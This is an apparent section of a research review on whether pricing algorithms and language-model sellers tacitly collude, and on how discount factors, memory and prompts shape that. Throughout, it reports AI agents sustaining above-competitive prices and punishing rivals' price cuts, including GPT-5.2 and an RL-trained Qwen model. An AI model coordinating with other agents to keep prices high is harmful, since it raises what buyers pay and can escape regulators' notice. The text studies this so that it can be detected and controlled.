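Each of these patterns appeared in about half of the runs. Prices were typically lower in booms when δ was between about 0.70 and 0.85, although the theory predicts this only below 0.583. As in the prisoner's dilemma, the learners behaved as if they were less patient than the agents in the theory. Lower prices in a boom can look like healthy competition, so a regulator could miss collusion that happens mainly in slumps.

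The constant price at δ = 0.96 also departs from the theory, but probably because the agents remembered the last prices and not whether demand had been high. They could not later tell a high price in a boom from the same price in a slump. When Ye let the agents remember the last state of demand as well, 57% of runs had higher prices in booms.

Forcing one agent to deviate had different results at the two values of δ. At δ = 0.96, the smallest possible price cut was profitable in only 17% of cases in a slump and 31% in a boom. The rival punished the cut with several rounds of low prices, and then both agents returned abruptly to the old price.

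At δ = 0.76, price cuts were profitable about 55% of the time. According to Ye, the agents already charged 0.5 so often during booms that, with one round of memory, they could not tell a normal boom from a punishment. They returned to high prices too soon for the punishment to work. The profits at δ = 0.76 are therefore weaker evidence of tacit collusion, even though they are well above the competitive level.

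More patient agents also lost less profit when their information was unequal. When only one agent could see the state of demand, profits fell by 43% at δ = 0.76 but by only 4% at δ = 0.96. Ye suggests that the uninformed agent treated its rival's lower prices during booms as cheating and retaliated. Hiding demand from both agents raised their profits slightly, so it would not have been a useful control on collusion.

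### Learners that have no discount factor

A discount factor is awkward to set for software that changes prices many times a day. If each round lasts two hours, δ = 0.99 makes a dollar a year from now worth less than 10⁻¹⁹ dollars today. Moving δ closer to 1 gives more sensible values, but Q-learning has difficulties when δ is near 1. Learners that use neural networks have a further problem, because one strategy may earn a higher discounted profit than another from some starting prices and a lower one from others. If the network cannot represent a strategy that is best from all starting prices, discounted profit does not determine which of the strategies it can represent is better.

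*Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (Frick, 2026) avoids this by training agents to maximise their average profit per round. To compare prices, such an agent adds up how far the profits that follow each price are above or below its long-run average, without discounting later rounds. For a cable shop that normally earns $150 a day, a price cut might bring in $35 more than average on the first day, followed by a day of competition in which the shop earns $100, or $50 less than average. The total is −$15, so the agent does better to keep its price high. An agent with δ = 0.35 would count the second day as a loss of only $17.50 and cut its price.

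An average-reward learner is therefore as patient as an agent can be, but that patience did not guarantee collusion. Frick trained 100 pairs of these learners for 50,000 rounds in Calvano and colleagues' market, using a method called *soft actor-critic*, in which one neural network chooses prices and another estimates their value. The mean profit gain was about 30%, with individual runs between 10% and 60%. This is far below the Q-learners' 85% at δ = 0.95, but the learning methods differ in too many ways to say how much of the difference is due to discounting.

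In forced-deviation tests, 36% of price cuts were unprofitable. In those cases, the rival punished the cut for one round and prices then climbed back gradually. Most of the profitable cuts gained only hundredths of a percent, so the agents gave up little profit by not making them.

These agents also learned much faster than Q-learners. With hourly repricing, their 50,000 rounds would take about six years, while the Q-learners' million rounds would take more than a century. Six years is still slow for a firm whose software starts from scratch in a real market, but it matters less if the firm can train the software in a simulation first.

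The training rule for such an agent has no discount factor δ, so a designer who wanted to make the agent short-sighted would have to replace its objective. Testing the agents still requires a discount factor, and Frick used 0.95 to decide whether a price cut was profitable. A lower value makes more cuts count as profitable, and at δ = 0 all of them do, so two auditors using different values could reach opposite conclusions about the same software.

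## High prices without foresight

A myopic agent has a reason to undercut any rival that charges well above the competitive benchmark, because the cut raises today's profit. But an agent that learns by trial and error can fail to discover this, and prices can then stay high even though no agent has reason to fear punishment.

### Learning only from the price charged

*The Impact of AI Design on Pricing* (Asker, Fershtman and Pakes, 2023) simulates two sellers of identical goods with δ = 0 and no memory. A unit costs 2 to supply, and buyers take one unit per round from the cheaper seller at any price up to 10. The competitive price is therefore just above 2, and the monopoly price is 10. Each seller keeps an estimate of the one-round profit from each possible price and always charges the price with the highest estimate.

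In one version, the sellers updated only the estimate for the price they had just charged. The median final price was 8.34, and none of the 100 runs ended below 5.06. In the other, each seller also worked out what every other price would have earned against its rival's price in that round. All 100 runs settled at 2.13 after about 105 rounds.

A smaller market with only three possible prices, 5, 7 and 10, helps explain the difference. Sellers that charge the same price split the sale, so at 10 each earns (10 − 2)/2 = 4. A seller that cut its price to 7 would take the whole sale and earn 7 − 2 = 5. The competitive price is 5, since a seller that charges more than a rival at 5 sells nothing.

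Suppose both sellers charge 10 and have the same profit estimates. Their estimate of the profit from charging 7 is low because the rival was charging 7 or less when they last tried that price. Each update moves an estimate a tenth of the way towards the profit observed or calculated.

| Price | Starting estimate | True profit against a rival at 10 | Final estimate, updating only the price charged | Estimate after nine rounds, updating every price |
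|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2.61 |
| 7 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 4.23 |
| 10 | 4.5 | 4 | 4 | 4.19 |

If the sellers update only the estimate for the price they charge, the estimate for 10 falls from 4.5 to 4 and stays there. It is still the highest, so both charge 10 forever and never discover that 7 would have earned 5. If they update the estimates for every price, the estimate for 7 overtakes the one for 10 after nine rounds and both sellers move to 7. Undercutting to 5 now earns 3, compared with 2.50 for staying at 7, and 14 rounds later both move to 5 and remain there.

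Two sellers charging the same price will keep it permanently once the profit from half the market at that price exceeds their profit estimates for every other price. High prices meet this condition more easily because half the market is worth more at 10 than at 3. Asker and colleagues prove that sellers that update only the estimate for the price they charged can get stuck at any price, depending on their starting estimates. If δ = 0, sellers that update the estimates for every price can settle only at a Nash equilibrium of the stage game.

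Adding sellers makes it harder for prices to get stuck above the competitive level, since more sellers have to choose the same price and share the sale. Every run with two sellers ended above the competitive price, compared with 71.5% of runs with three, 20% with four and 0.1% with ten.

Even frequent random experiments can leave prices well above the competitive level. On the schedule with the most experimentation tested, two sellers were still choosing at random 40% of the time after 10,000 rounds and had tried every price at least 48 times. Their median price was 4.15, about twice the competitive level. One successful experiment moves an estimate only a tenth of the way toward the new result, and the rival's price may have changed before the next experiment.

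A less demanding remedy is to build into the algorithm the fact that demand slopes down. If a seller has just sold some quantity at one price, it would have sold no more at a higher price and no less at a lower one. The algorithm therefore lowers any estimate for a higher price that implies more sales, and raises any estimate for a lower price that implies fewer. This requires no information about the rival or the exact shape of demand. With this rule, all 100 runs ended between 2.03 and 3.84, and the sellers settled at least ten times faster.

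The rule would not dislodge the two sellers already charging 10 in the example. Each can be sure of selling only half a unit at 7, which is worth 2.50, less than its existing estimate of 3. The rule works earlier in learning. A seller that charges 7 and sells nothing would have sold nothing at 10 either, so its estimate for 10 falls before it can settle there.

A related failure occurs in finance, where some of the trading agents in Dou and colleagues' study kept trading cautiously even when more aggressive trades looked more profitable. According to Fortune, the study's term for this is "artificial stupidity".

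### Errors that rise and fall together

The sellers in the three-price example never try 7 again, so they cannot correct their mistake. But Banchio and Mantegazza (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, found that agents can keep cooperating even if they never stop experimenting. They studied Q-learners without memory in a prisoner's dilemma. Each agent gets 2g if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 + g and the cooperator gets g, where g is between 1 and 2. At g = 1.8, an agent gets 0.2 more by defecting than by cooperating, whatever the other agent does.

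While both agents cooperate, each earns 3.6, and an occasional experiment with defection earns 3.8. Eventually one agent's estimate for defecting becomes higher than its estimate for cooperating, and it switches. Its partner now does badly by cooperating and soon defects as well, so both earn 2. Each agent then updates its estimate for defecting in almost every round, and that estimate falls quickly. They rarely cooperate, so the estimate for cooperating stays close to its earlier level. It is soon the higher of the two again, and both agents return to cooperating.

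Banchio and Mantegazza call this *spontaneous coupling*. The agents experiment independently, but their errors move together because each agent's payoff depends on what both do. In their theory, the cycle can persist if the probability ε of experimenting is below

$$1-\sqrt{\frac{2-g}{g}}$$

and the starting estimates are suitable. At g = 1.8 this limit is 67%. With ε at 10%, their formula has the agents preferring cooperation about 99% of the time. The discount factor appears in neither result. Their simulations did use δ = 0.9, but agents without memory cannot retaliate however patient they are. The cycle disappears if the agents update both actions at the same speed, for instance because someone tells them what the other action would have earned.

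### High prices that take too long to fade

In practice, the discount factor does affect learners without memory. Xu and Zhao (2026), in *Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion*, simulated the same prisoner's dilemma and found that lowering δ from 0.99 to 0.01 substantially reduced cooperation when g was 1.6 or less. They attribute the mismatch to the theory's assumption that each learning step is vanishingly small.

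They also prove that high prices cannot last indefinitely in a class of games that includes this prisoner's dilemma and price competition between two sellers of identical goods. If the agents keep experimenting, but rarely, they spend nearly all their time at the competitive equilibrium in the long run. But the time this takes grows extremely fast as δ rises.

The delay comes from failed experiments. Suppose an agent earns 3 per round at its usual price and has δ = 0.9, so its estimate for that price is 3/(1 − 0.9) = 30. It tries a new price and earns nothing. The Q-learning rule moves the estimate for the new price towards 0 + 0.9 × 30 = 27, because the calculation includes the discounted value of returning to the best price afterwards. If the estimate for the new price was 15, the update raises it even though the agent earned nothing.

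These inflated estimates interrupt the undercutting that would bring prices down. An agent that cuts to a low price may win every customer and still earn less than its estimate, so it lowers the estimate and abandons the price. Its rival has been losing sales and is also looking for another price, so both can return to high prices. Each episode removes some of the inflation, but failed experiments restore it. With δ = 0, a failed experiment moves the estimate towards zero instead. A shorter horizon therefore helps prices to fall here, even though no threat was keeping them high.

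When Xu and Zhao prevented just one of two sellers from trying unprofitable prices, the market became competitive in a manageable time. This may explain why Lambin earlier found that prices fell to the competitive level when only a newly arrived seller was experimenting. But Xu and Zhao also show that if both sellers stop experimenting, any price they share can last for ever. A firm that freezes its software after training could therefore keep a high price that further experiments would eventually have removed.

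### A model that leans towards high prices

Competing sellers may also buy their pricing advice from the same source. *LLM Collusion* (Cao and Hu, 2026) analyses two sellers that follow recommendations from one language model. Their payoffs are the same as in Banchio and Mantegazza's game. In each round the model favours either a high or a low price, and each seller independently receives the favoured recommendation with some probability, which Cao and Hu call *output fidelity*.

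When g = 1.8, fidelity is 90% and the model favours the high price half the time, sellers that receive high-price advice earn 3.28 on average, and those that receive low-price advice earn 2.32. High-price advice looks better only because the rival has usually received it too. Whatever the rival charges, a seller earns 0.2 more by charging the low price than the high one.

If the provider retrains the model on these results, the model leans further towards high prices. In this example, a model that starts out favouring the high price more than about 2% of the time ends up favouring it about 98% of the time. A high price can sustain itself in this way if fidelity is above

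$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1+\sqrt{\frac{2-g}{g}}\right)$$

This is 67% at g = 1.8 and 91% at g = 1.2. The condition is the same as Banchio and Mantegazza's, because an agent that experiments with probability ε takes its preferred action with probability 1 − ε/2. In both models, a high price seems profitable because the other seller tends to charge it at the same time.

Firms that want consistent answers usually reduce the randomness in a language model's output. This raises fidelity, which increases the risk. Using different models might not remove that risk because, as Cao and Hu point out, developers train on overlapping material and often train smaller models on the outputs of leading ones.

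The result is theoretical and depends on a provider retraining its model on prices and profits from competing sellers. It involves no discount factor or punishment, so making the sellers' agents short-sighted would not affect it.

### Removing punishment without lowering bids

The electricity markets from the first section are a direct test of what happens to high prices when agents lose both memory and foresight. Seredyński and Tsaousoglou trained four generators in 18 versions of a small network, with transmission limits on or off, three levels of demand and three degrees of difference between the generators' costs. Each generator could see its own output and profit and the price at every point in the network, but not its rivals' bids. Without transmission limits, prices were only modestly higher than under marginal-cost bidding. With the limits, markups were much larger, and they tended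 to rise as demand increased and as the generators' costs became more similar.

The researchers chose three of the markets with transmission limits to study more closely. In each, bids were fairly stable and below the maximum, and at least one generator could have earned more in the short run by changing its bid. They ran the forced-deviation test on each market before and after retraining the agents with a near-zero δ and a much shorter memory. They also let the generators take turns choosing the best bid for the current round, starting from the bids originally learned.

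| Market | Response to a forced deviation | After retraining | When generators take turns choosing their best bids |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low demand, large cost differences | All three rivals bid lower, cutting the deviator's profit | No reliable fall in bids; punishment gone | Profits rise at first, then mostly fall below the original level |
| Low demand, medium cost differences | Two of three rivals bid lower, cutting the deviator's profit | No reliable fall in bids; punishment gone | Profits rise at first, then fall below the original level |
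| Medium demand, large cost differences | No clear punishment; the deviator keeps its gain | Bids close to the original; still no punishment | No such pattern |

In the second market, the rival that did not respond may have left punishment to the other two, which had enough spare capacity to punish without its help.

Some generators even raised their bids after retraining. Because the researchers changed δ and memory together, the results don't show which change removed the punishment. The shorter memory may have been enough on its own.

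Seredyński and Tsaousoglou conclude that market power from congested transmission lines kept some of the bids high in the two low-demand markets and probably explains the high bids in the third market.

This explains why generators bid above cost, but not why they passed up bids that would have earned them more. The researchers had chosen these markets partly because such bids existed. A myopic agent that learned well would have switched to them, so imperfect learning may also have kept bids high. Calculating the best immediate bid for each retrained agent would help separate the two explanations.

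### Do Q-learners really punish?

If high prices can survive for so many other reasons, the punishments in Calvano and colleagues' experiment may not have sustained the high prices there. The researchers distinguish *genuine* collusion, in which rewards and punishments hold prices up, from *spurious* collusion, in which the algorithms have failed to find a profitable price cut.

They call their result genuine collusion for three reasons. Rivals responded to forced price cuts, which were rarely profitable. The agents could have gained very little profit by deviating. Collusion also shrank when the agents had a lower δ or no memory.

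Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained 1,024 pairs of Q-learners in the same market and reproduced the response to price cuts. They then froze the agents' Q-tables and ran other tests. In the table below, the collusion index is 0 at the competitive price and 1 at the monopoly price.

| Test | Result | Could real punishment produce it? |
|---|---|---|
| Force a one-round price cut | The rival cuts too in 99% of pairs, and the cut is unprofitable in 92% | Yes |
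| Force a one-round price increase | The rival cuts its price in 94% of pairs | Yes, if it punishes any change |
| Pair agents with strangers | The collusion index falls from 0.67 to 0.13 | Yes, if punishment is specific to the pair |
| Pair agents with a grim-trigger player | 77% undercut it within four rounds and never cooperate again | Yes, if they have learned only about milder punishments |
| Calculate the most profitable way to deviate | It raises profit by 17.5% on average | No, if punishment must deter every deviation |

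The return to high prices after a forced cut is weak evidence of a strategy that punishes and then forgives. In 89% of the trained pairs, the agents' tables lead to the same final price or cycle from every possible combination of last-round prices, of which there are only 225. Even pairs of random tables returned to their earlier prices 70% of the time, compared with 99% for trained pairs.

Only the last test in the table clearly separates the two accounts. Once a rival's table is fixed, finding the best plan against it is a small enough problem for a computer to solve exactly. Only 124 of the 2,048 agents had nothing to gain by deviating.

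A price cut can be unprofitable on its own but profitable as part of a longer plan. Suppose a cable shop gains $35 from a cut, and its usual reaction to the price war that follows costs it $50 the next day. At δ = 0.95, the shop loses 0.95 × 50 − 35 = $12.50 overall. If a better reaction would cost only $20, the shop could gain 35 − 0.95 × 20 = $16 from the same cut. The forced-deviation test does not detect this because the agent returns to its usual behaviour after the first cut.

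These results seem to conflict with Calvano and colleagues' finding that about half of their pairs were in equilibrium. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso think the earlier check covered only one-step changes from the prices the agents normally charge. They also trained most of their agents for a fixed two million rounds, with a restart every 10,000, instead of using Calvano and colleagues' stopping rule. When they did use that rule, the average gain from the best plan fell to 10.4%, but they tried this with only five pairs. Training more pairs under the original rule would show more reliably how much the agents could gain.

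The effects of δ and memory are not conclusive either. Xu and Zhao's learners had no memory and could not punish, yet high prices lasted longer when δ was higher. Removing memory from Calvano and colleagues' agents prevents punishment, but it also shrinks each agent's table from 3,375 entries to 15, so each entry is updated far more often.

Q-learning can produce both kinds of collusion. *Learning to Charge More* (Chica, Guo and Lerman, 2026) proves that sellers can lock in a high price because they never learn that undercutting is profitable, and that the same process can lock in the competitive price. It also identifies Q-tables that amount to grim trigger and are in equilibrium if the sellers are patient enough.

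In Calvano and colleagues' market, the agents' reactions make the most obvious price cut unprofitable, which is a form of punishment. But high prices also seem to depend on the agents not finding better ways to deviate. A more capable optimiser might break up this arrangement, but it might also learn punishments that work against every deviation.

### What a short horizon can remove

Setting δ to zero removes any reason to fear punishment, but how far prices then fall depends on how the agents learn. Asker and colleagues also studied sellers that remembered the previous round's prices, and with 25 possible prices they found:

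| How the sellers learn | Median price at δ = 0.95 | Median price at δ = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Only from the price charged | 10.00 | 8.75 |
| From every possible price | 6.25 | 2.09 or 2.51 (competitive) |

The last entry follows from their proof about which prices such sellers can settle on. A horizon limit removes the whole markup over the competitive price for sellers that evaluate every price, but only about a sixth of it for the others.

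Better learning alone does not make patient sellers price competitively. At δ = 0.95, building into the algorithm the fact that demand slopes down lowered the median price only from 10 to 7.50. A designer who wants competitive prices from agents like these should therefore both shorten their planning horizon and have them evaluate prices they did not charge.

If prices stay high after that, the designer can calculate how much each agent would gain today by changing only its own price. A large gain means the agents are still making mistakes, perhaps because they all rely on one model that has learned from misleading averages. If no agent would gain, the price is already the competitive benchmark, and lowering it would require changing the market, such as by adding another seller or more transmission capacity.

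## Language model agents told to be patient or short-sighted

A Q-learner's update rule includes a discount factor, δ, but a language model that sets prices based on its instructions and some market history has no such parameter. How much weight it gives to future profit depends on its instructions, what the rest of the prompt implies about how long the game will last, and what its developers rewarded in training. A model told to "count only today's profit" may therefore still price differently from an agent with δ = 0.

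### Putting the discount factor in the prompt

*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* tests the most direct approach, stating the discount factor δ in the prompt. The sellers are copies of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, an open model trained to reason step by step before answering, and they compete in Calvano and colleagues' market. Each round, an agent receives its unit cost, discount factor, previous plan and up to 100 rounds of market history. It then sets a price, explains the choice and writes a new plan. The prompt leaves out how customers respond to prices and when the game will end.

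The researchers ran each condition ten times. A run stopped when the sellers' prices had stayed within 5% of each other for 100 rounds, or after 1,000 rounds if that never happened. They also ran four of the conditions five times each with GPT-5-mini, a small commercial model from OpenAI. The percentages in the table compare the average price with the competitive benchmark of $1.47. The profit gains come from the market's demand formula, assuming both sellers charge the average price.

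| Condition | DeepSeek: price | Profit gain (Δ) | GPT-5-mini: price | Profit gain (Δ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both patient (δ = 0.95) | $1.80 (+22%) | 0.91 | $2.31 (+57%) | 0.14 |
| Both myopic (δ = 0) | $1.47 (about 0%) | 0.00 | $1.05 (−29%) | −1.75 |
| One patient, one myopic | $1.62 (+10%) | 0.49 | $2.00 (+36%) | 0.96 |
| Both patient, one cannot see its rival's prices | $1.58 (+7%) | 0.36 | $2.09 (+42%) | 0.83 |

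Ten runs is a small sample, but the DeepSeek averages varied by less than three cents between runs, so chance is unlikely to explain the differences between conditions. Two patient agents earned about nine-tenths of the extra profit available from monopoly, and two myopic agents earned none of it. The experiment does not show where between δ = 0 and δ = 0.95 the high prices disappear. Under grim trigger, sustaining a price of $1.80 in this market requires a δ of only about 0.26, so both settings are far from the threshold.

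The researchers did not force any agent to deviate, so the evidence that the threat of a price war held the price at $1.80 is indirect. The patient agents often wrote about avoiding price wars. But $1.80 is also the price that a single seller with no rival would choose in this market. That may be a coincidence, or it may mean that the patient agents were partly setting prices as if they had no rival.

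### Why one short-sighted agent was not enough

In theory, agents cannot tacitly collude when one of them is myopic, but the mixed pair (one patient agent and one myopic agent) still had a price 10% above the benchmark. In a representative run, the patient agent charged $1.65 and the myopic one $1.60.

The myopic agent roughly followed its instructions. Against a rival at $1.65, the most profitable price for that day is about $1.55, and charging $1.60 instead reduces the day's profit by only about 1%. The patient agent behaved more unusually, keeping its price up while its rival undercut it. This can be sensible without any threat, because when one seller raises its price, a higher price becomes more profitable for its rival too. A patient seller that expected its rival always to choose the most profitable price for the day would do best at about $1.63, and the rival would then charge about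 $1.54. Those two prices average $1.59, which accounts for most of the increase over $1.47.

Both sellers in that run earned more than they would have under competition, and the myopic one earned about 13% more than its patient rival. Shortening one agent's horizon can therefore remove the threat of punishment and still leave buyers paying too much, because the other agent can lead prices up.

In the condition with a restricted view, both agents had δ = 0.95 but only one could see its rival's past prices. The agent without that information settled on $1.60 and stayed there. The other tried $1.65, got no response, and from round 41 tested undercutting its rival. It ended at $1.55, close to the best price for a single day. The better-informed seller undercut the other, as the theory of imperfect monitoring predicts. The experiment has no condition in which neither agent can see the other's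 past prices. Prices might then fall further, or rise if the agents misjudge demand in the same way.

### A second model that reacted differently

With GPT-5-mini, the price was again highest for two patient agents and lowest for two myopic ones. Making one agent myopic removed over half of the markup with DeepSeek but only about a third with GPT-5-mini. Hiding prices from one agent removed about two-thirds of the markup with DeepSeek and a quarter with GPT-5-mini.

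Two patient GPT-5-mini agents charged $2.31, which was above the monopoly price of about $1.92 and so too high to maximize their combined profits. They earned only about 7% more than competing sellers would. When one of the agents was myopic, the price fell to $2.00, and the sellers' profits rose by nearly 40% because the price was closer to the monopoly level. Buyers also benefited from the lower price.

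The two myopic agents were also making a mistake by charging $1.05, since either could have more than tripled its profit that same day by raising its price to about $1.33. An agent with δ = 0 that optimised well would have done this, bringing the price back towards $1.47. The instruction to ignore the future seems to have made GPT-5-mini compete harder than its short-term interest justified. A price below the benchmark is evidence that the prompt changed more than the agent's patience, even though it can look like a successful control.

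### More sellers and mixed software

The researchers also varied who the patient agents were competing against. They report prices 36%, 11% and 3% above the benchmark with three, four and five DeepSeek sellers. Those percentages all use the benchmark for two sellers, although the competitive price falls as sellers are added. The demand formula gives a different picture when each price is compared with the benchmark for its own number of sellers:

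| Patient sellers | Price | Competitive benchmark | Price above benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $1.80 | $1.47 | 22% |
| 3 | $2.00 | $1.37 | 46% |
| 4 | $1.63 | $1.33 | 23% |
| 5 | $1.51 | $1.31 | 15% |

Three sellers charged exactly the price that one owner of all three shops would choose. With five sellers, prices never settled within 1,000 rounds. The price reported for them is an average of the lowest price in the last round, so it probably understates what buyers paid. Adding sellers made coordination slower and less stable but did not make the market competitive.

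A patient DeepSeek agent also failed to settle with a Q-learner that had learned to price against another Q-learner. Prices ended 2% above the benchmark when the Q-learner had stopped learning and 8% above it when learning continued. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* attributes this to the Q-learner's inability to interpret the language model's attempts to cooperate. Unfamiliarity may explain it just as well, since Calvano and colleagues' Q-learners also lost most of their profit gain when paired with Q-learners they had not trained with. A difference in model size had little effect on prices. A DeepSeek model with 32 billion parameters and one with 14 billion reached a price 21% above the benchmark, though they took more than twice as long as two of the larger models.

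### Models that ignored the instruction

DeepSeek and GPT-5-mini priced lower when their prompts made them short-sighted. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (Tran and Yu, 2026) tested many more models in the same market, and most of them hardly reacted. The goal in one version of the prompt was to maximize total profit over all periods. In the other, it was to maximize profit in the current period, with the added statement that future profit did not count.

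The table gives average prices on a scale where 0 is the competitive benchmark and 1 is the monopoly price. The first seven rows are open-weight models, which anyone can download. Tran and Yu ran GPT-5.2, a larger commercial model from OpenAI, at high reasoning effort with a prompt based on Fish and colleagues' study.

| Model | Told to maximise total profit | Told that only the current period counts |
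|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 2.02 | 2.16 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.86 | 2.16 |
| Qwen3-8B with reasoning (two runs) | 0.50 and 0.48 | 0.69 and 0.39 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| Phi-4 | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 0.26 | −0.54 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.23 | 0.01 |

Among the open-weight models, only OLMo-2-13B moved by clearly more than the margin of error, and like GPT-5-mini it ended up below the benchmark.

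The likely reason is that foresight was not keeping these prices high. Tran and Yu multiplied every amount of money in the market by ten. This should not affect the price index of any equilibrium, collusive or competitive, because costs and customers' budgets rise in proportion. But the index changed for six of the seven open-weight set-ups, and Phi-4's fell from 0.85 to −0.09. These models seem to have been choosing numbers that looked like reasonable prices, and an instruction about the future cannot remove that habit.

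It is harder to say why DeepSeek's model behaved so differently from Qwen3-32B, which is about the same size. DeepSeek's model reasoned before answering and had an explicit number for δ, while Qwen3-32B answered without reasoning and had no explicit number. Reasoning alone does not seem to be enough, because Qwen3-8B also reasoned and still did not respond reliably. For now, an owner would have to test the particular model and prompt.

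### A future that may not arrive

A prompt can also shorten an agent's horizon by describing the situation, without changing the goal. Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, told models the probability that a prisoner's dilemma would stop after each round. Mutual cooperation paid 3 points, mutual defection 1, a lone defector 5 and a lone cooperator 0. The critical discount factor is therefore (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5. Stopping probabilities of 10%, 25% and 75% correspond to discount factors (δ) of 0.90, 0.75 and 0.25, so cooperation can be an equilibrium in the first two cases but not the third.

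The models played tournaments against each other and against ten fixed strategies such as tit-for-tat and grim trigger. After each of five phases, the more successful types of player gained copies and the less successful ones lost them. The two newer models cooperated at these rates:

| Chance of stopping each round | Effective δ | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.90 | 85% | 88% |
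| 25% | 0.75 | 77% | 87% |
| 75% | 0.25 | 2% | 96% |

Cooperation by Google's Gemini model fell slightly while it was still sustainable and collapsed once it was not, much as the theory predicts. OpenAI's model cooperated equally often at 10% and 25%, and more often at 75%. In the 75% tournament, other players exploited OpenAI's model so badly that it had died out by the third phase, and Gemini finished with 16 of the 24 places.

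The increase in cooperation to 96% may reflect shorter matches rather than a change in the strategy of OpenAI's model. With a 75% chance of stopping after each round, matches last 1.33 rounds on average, so three-quarters of all moves are opening moves. With a 10% chance, only about a tenth are. A model that usually opens by cooperating and sometimes retaliates later would therefore cooperate more often in short matches. Either way, the model rarely defected, even though most matches ended after one round and cooperating had little future benefit.

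The models often mentioned the chance of stopping in the short written reasons they gave for their moves, and Payne and Alloui-Cros argue that this reasoning shaped their decisions. Some of the reasoning was poor. In one match, Gemini treated a 25% chance of stopping as a reason to put short-term points first, although a discount factor of δ = 0.75 is well above what cooperation requires.

Each tournament ran only once, with small models that newer ones have since replaced, so the percentages are rough. The cooperation rates also depend on which other players were still in the tournament. In a separate run with a 10% chance of stopping, models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all cooperated more than 92% of the time when the only other players were one that moved at random and one that estimated its opponent's strategy. This is worrying for pricing agents, because cooperation may be easiest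 in a market where every seller uses a language model.

### Expecting a price war and starting one

Language models often write as though they expect retaliation. In a study by Fish and colleagues, GPT-4 sellers wrote about price wars and tended to follow a rival's previous price. The researchers took both as signs that the agents would punish a price cut.

Neither sign is conclusive. A seller that cares only about today's profit also lowers its price when a rival does, because a cheaper rival makes a lower price more profitable. In this market it would match roughly 40% of a 10% cut. With one of Fish and colleagues' prompts, GPT-4's price moved by about 10 cents for each dollar of difference in the rival's previous price. Tran and Yu found a stronger link, of 21 cents, in the open-weight model gpt-oss-20b when it was instructed to ignore the future and so had no motive to punish a rival.

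They therefore used a more careful version of the forced-deviation test. They copied a running market, made one agent in the copy cut its price for a single round, and compared how its rival behaved in the two versions. Where possible, both versions used the same random draws, so any difference came from the cut. A response of 1 means the rival matched the whole cut.

None of the prompted open-weight models passed this test for punishment. Some mentioned price wars or retaliation in up to 16% of their responses but did not retaliate. GPT-5.2 mentioned them in 46% of its responses and did retaliate, matching a rival's 10% price cut in full with its next price. With the short-sighted goal, such mentions fell to 2%, and GPT-5.2 matched only 45% of the cut, for one round, much as a seller maximizing only its current profit would.

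The clearest comparison comes from a session in which two GPT-5.2 agents had settled at about $1.81. At least one agent's notes contained a rule to match price cuts, which punishes a rival for undercutting. Tran and Yu rebuilt the market with the same history and notes, and changed only the sentence stating the goal. The patient version matched every cut in full. The short-sighted version followed about 40%, although the rule was still in its notes.

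This test covered only four price cuts in one session, which the researchers chose because its price was high. GPT-5.2 also punished clumsily. Only two of its eight sessions settled at prices typical of a cartel. In another, both agents held a price of about $2.56, far above the monopoly level, and earned 39% less than they would have under competition. Across all eight sessions, profits were not reliably higher than competitive profits.

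Seeing a rival's orders did not lead to punishment either. Tran and Yu also simulated a financial market in which two traders know an asset's value and would earn more if both traded cautiously. In all 24 tests where prompted traders could see each other's orders, they showed no significant response to a rival that traded more aggressively. Qwen3-8B traders became more aggressive over time when they could see their rival's orders. Because there was no threat of punishment, hiding the orders would only have removed a reason to compete.

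### Training with and without foresight

Prompts don't change a model's habits, but further training can. Tran and Yu used reinforcement learning to train small language models to set prices. For each situation, their method samples a group of runs and makes the answers that earned more than the group's average more likely. With a discount factor of δ = 0.9, the training credited each price with that round's profit and discounted profits from later rounds, including any loss from retaliation. With δ = 0, it credited each price only with that round's profit.

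The main model was Qwen3-0.6B, which has 0.6 billion parameters. It trained in episodes of 16 rounds against one of three rivals:

- In self-play, the rival was another copy of the model.
- The tit-for-tat rival always charged whatever the model had charged in the previous round.
- The cheating rival charged the monopoly price but undercut it by 10–25% in about half of all rounds. It stopped for ten rounds if the model answered a cut with a costly price war.

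After training, the researchers paired each model with a copy of itself and forced one copy to cut its price by 10%. The table shows the first training run for each combination. The last column is the total effect of the cut on the agent that made it, measured in rounds of competitive profit.

| Rival in training | δ in training | Price index with a copy | Share of the cut that the copy followed | Effect on the deviator |
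|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 0.9 | 0.06 | 0% | −0.08 |
| Self-play | 0 | 0.00 | 3% | −0.19 |
| Tit-for-tat | 0.9 | 1.17 | 0% | +0.39 |
| Tit-for-tat | 0 | 0.02 | 2% | −0.16 |
| Cheating | 0.9 | 1.16 | 100% | −0.18 |
| Cheating | 0 | 0.05 | 3% | −0.17 |

All three models trained without foresight priced close to the competitive benchmark. Foresight made little difference in self-play because the model's copy never systematically undercut it, so the model learned nothing about punishment. Against the other two rivals, foresight led to a price of about $2.00.

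Copies of the two high-priced models charge the same price and earn about 50% more than in competition, but the models respond differently to price cuts. The model trained against tit-for-tat had learned only not to cut its own price. When one copy was forced to cut, the other ignored it, so undercutting would have been profitable, and the high price survived because neither copy tried it. The model trained against the cheating rival had learned to match cuts, which made undercutting unprofitable.

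No one had rewarded that model for protecting a high price from other copies of itself. In training, the cheating rival returned to the monopoly price after each cut, whatever the model did. By copying the rival's last price, the model undercut it in the next round and profited immediately. When two copies competed, the same habit punished price cuts. Firms that buy the same pricing software could end up punishing each other's price cuts in this way without intending to.

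The punishment was weak and unreliable. Tran and Yu repeated this training nine times. Seven of the resulting pairs held a high price, but a 10% price cut lost money in only four. Cuts of up to 5% were generally profitable, while cuts of 20% were not. In the other two pairs, prices fell to around cost or lower.

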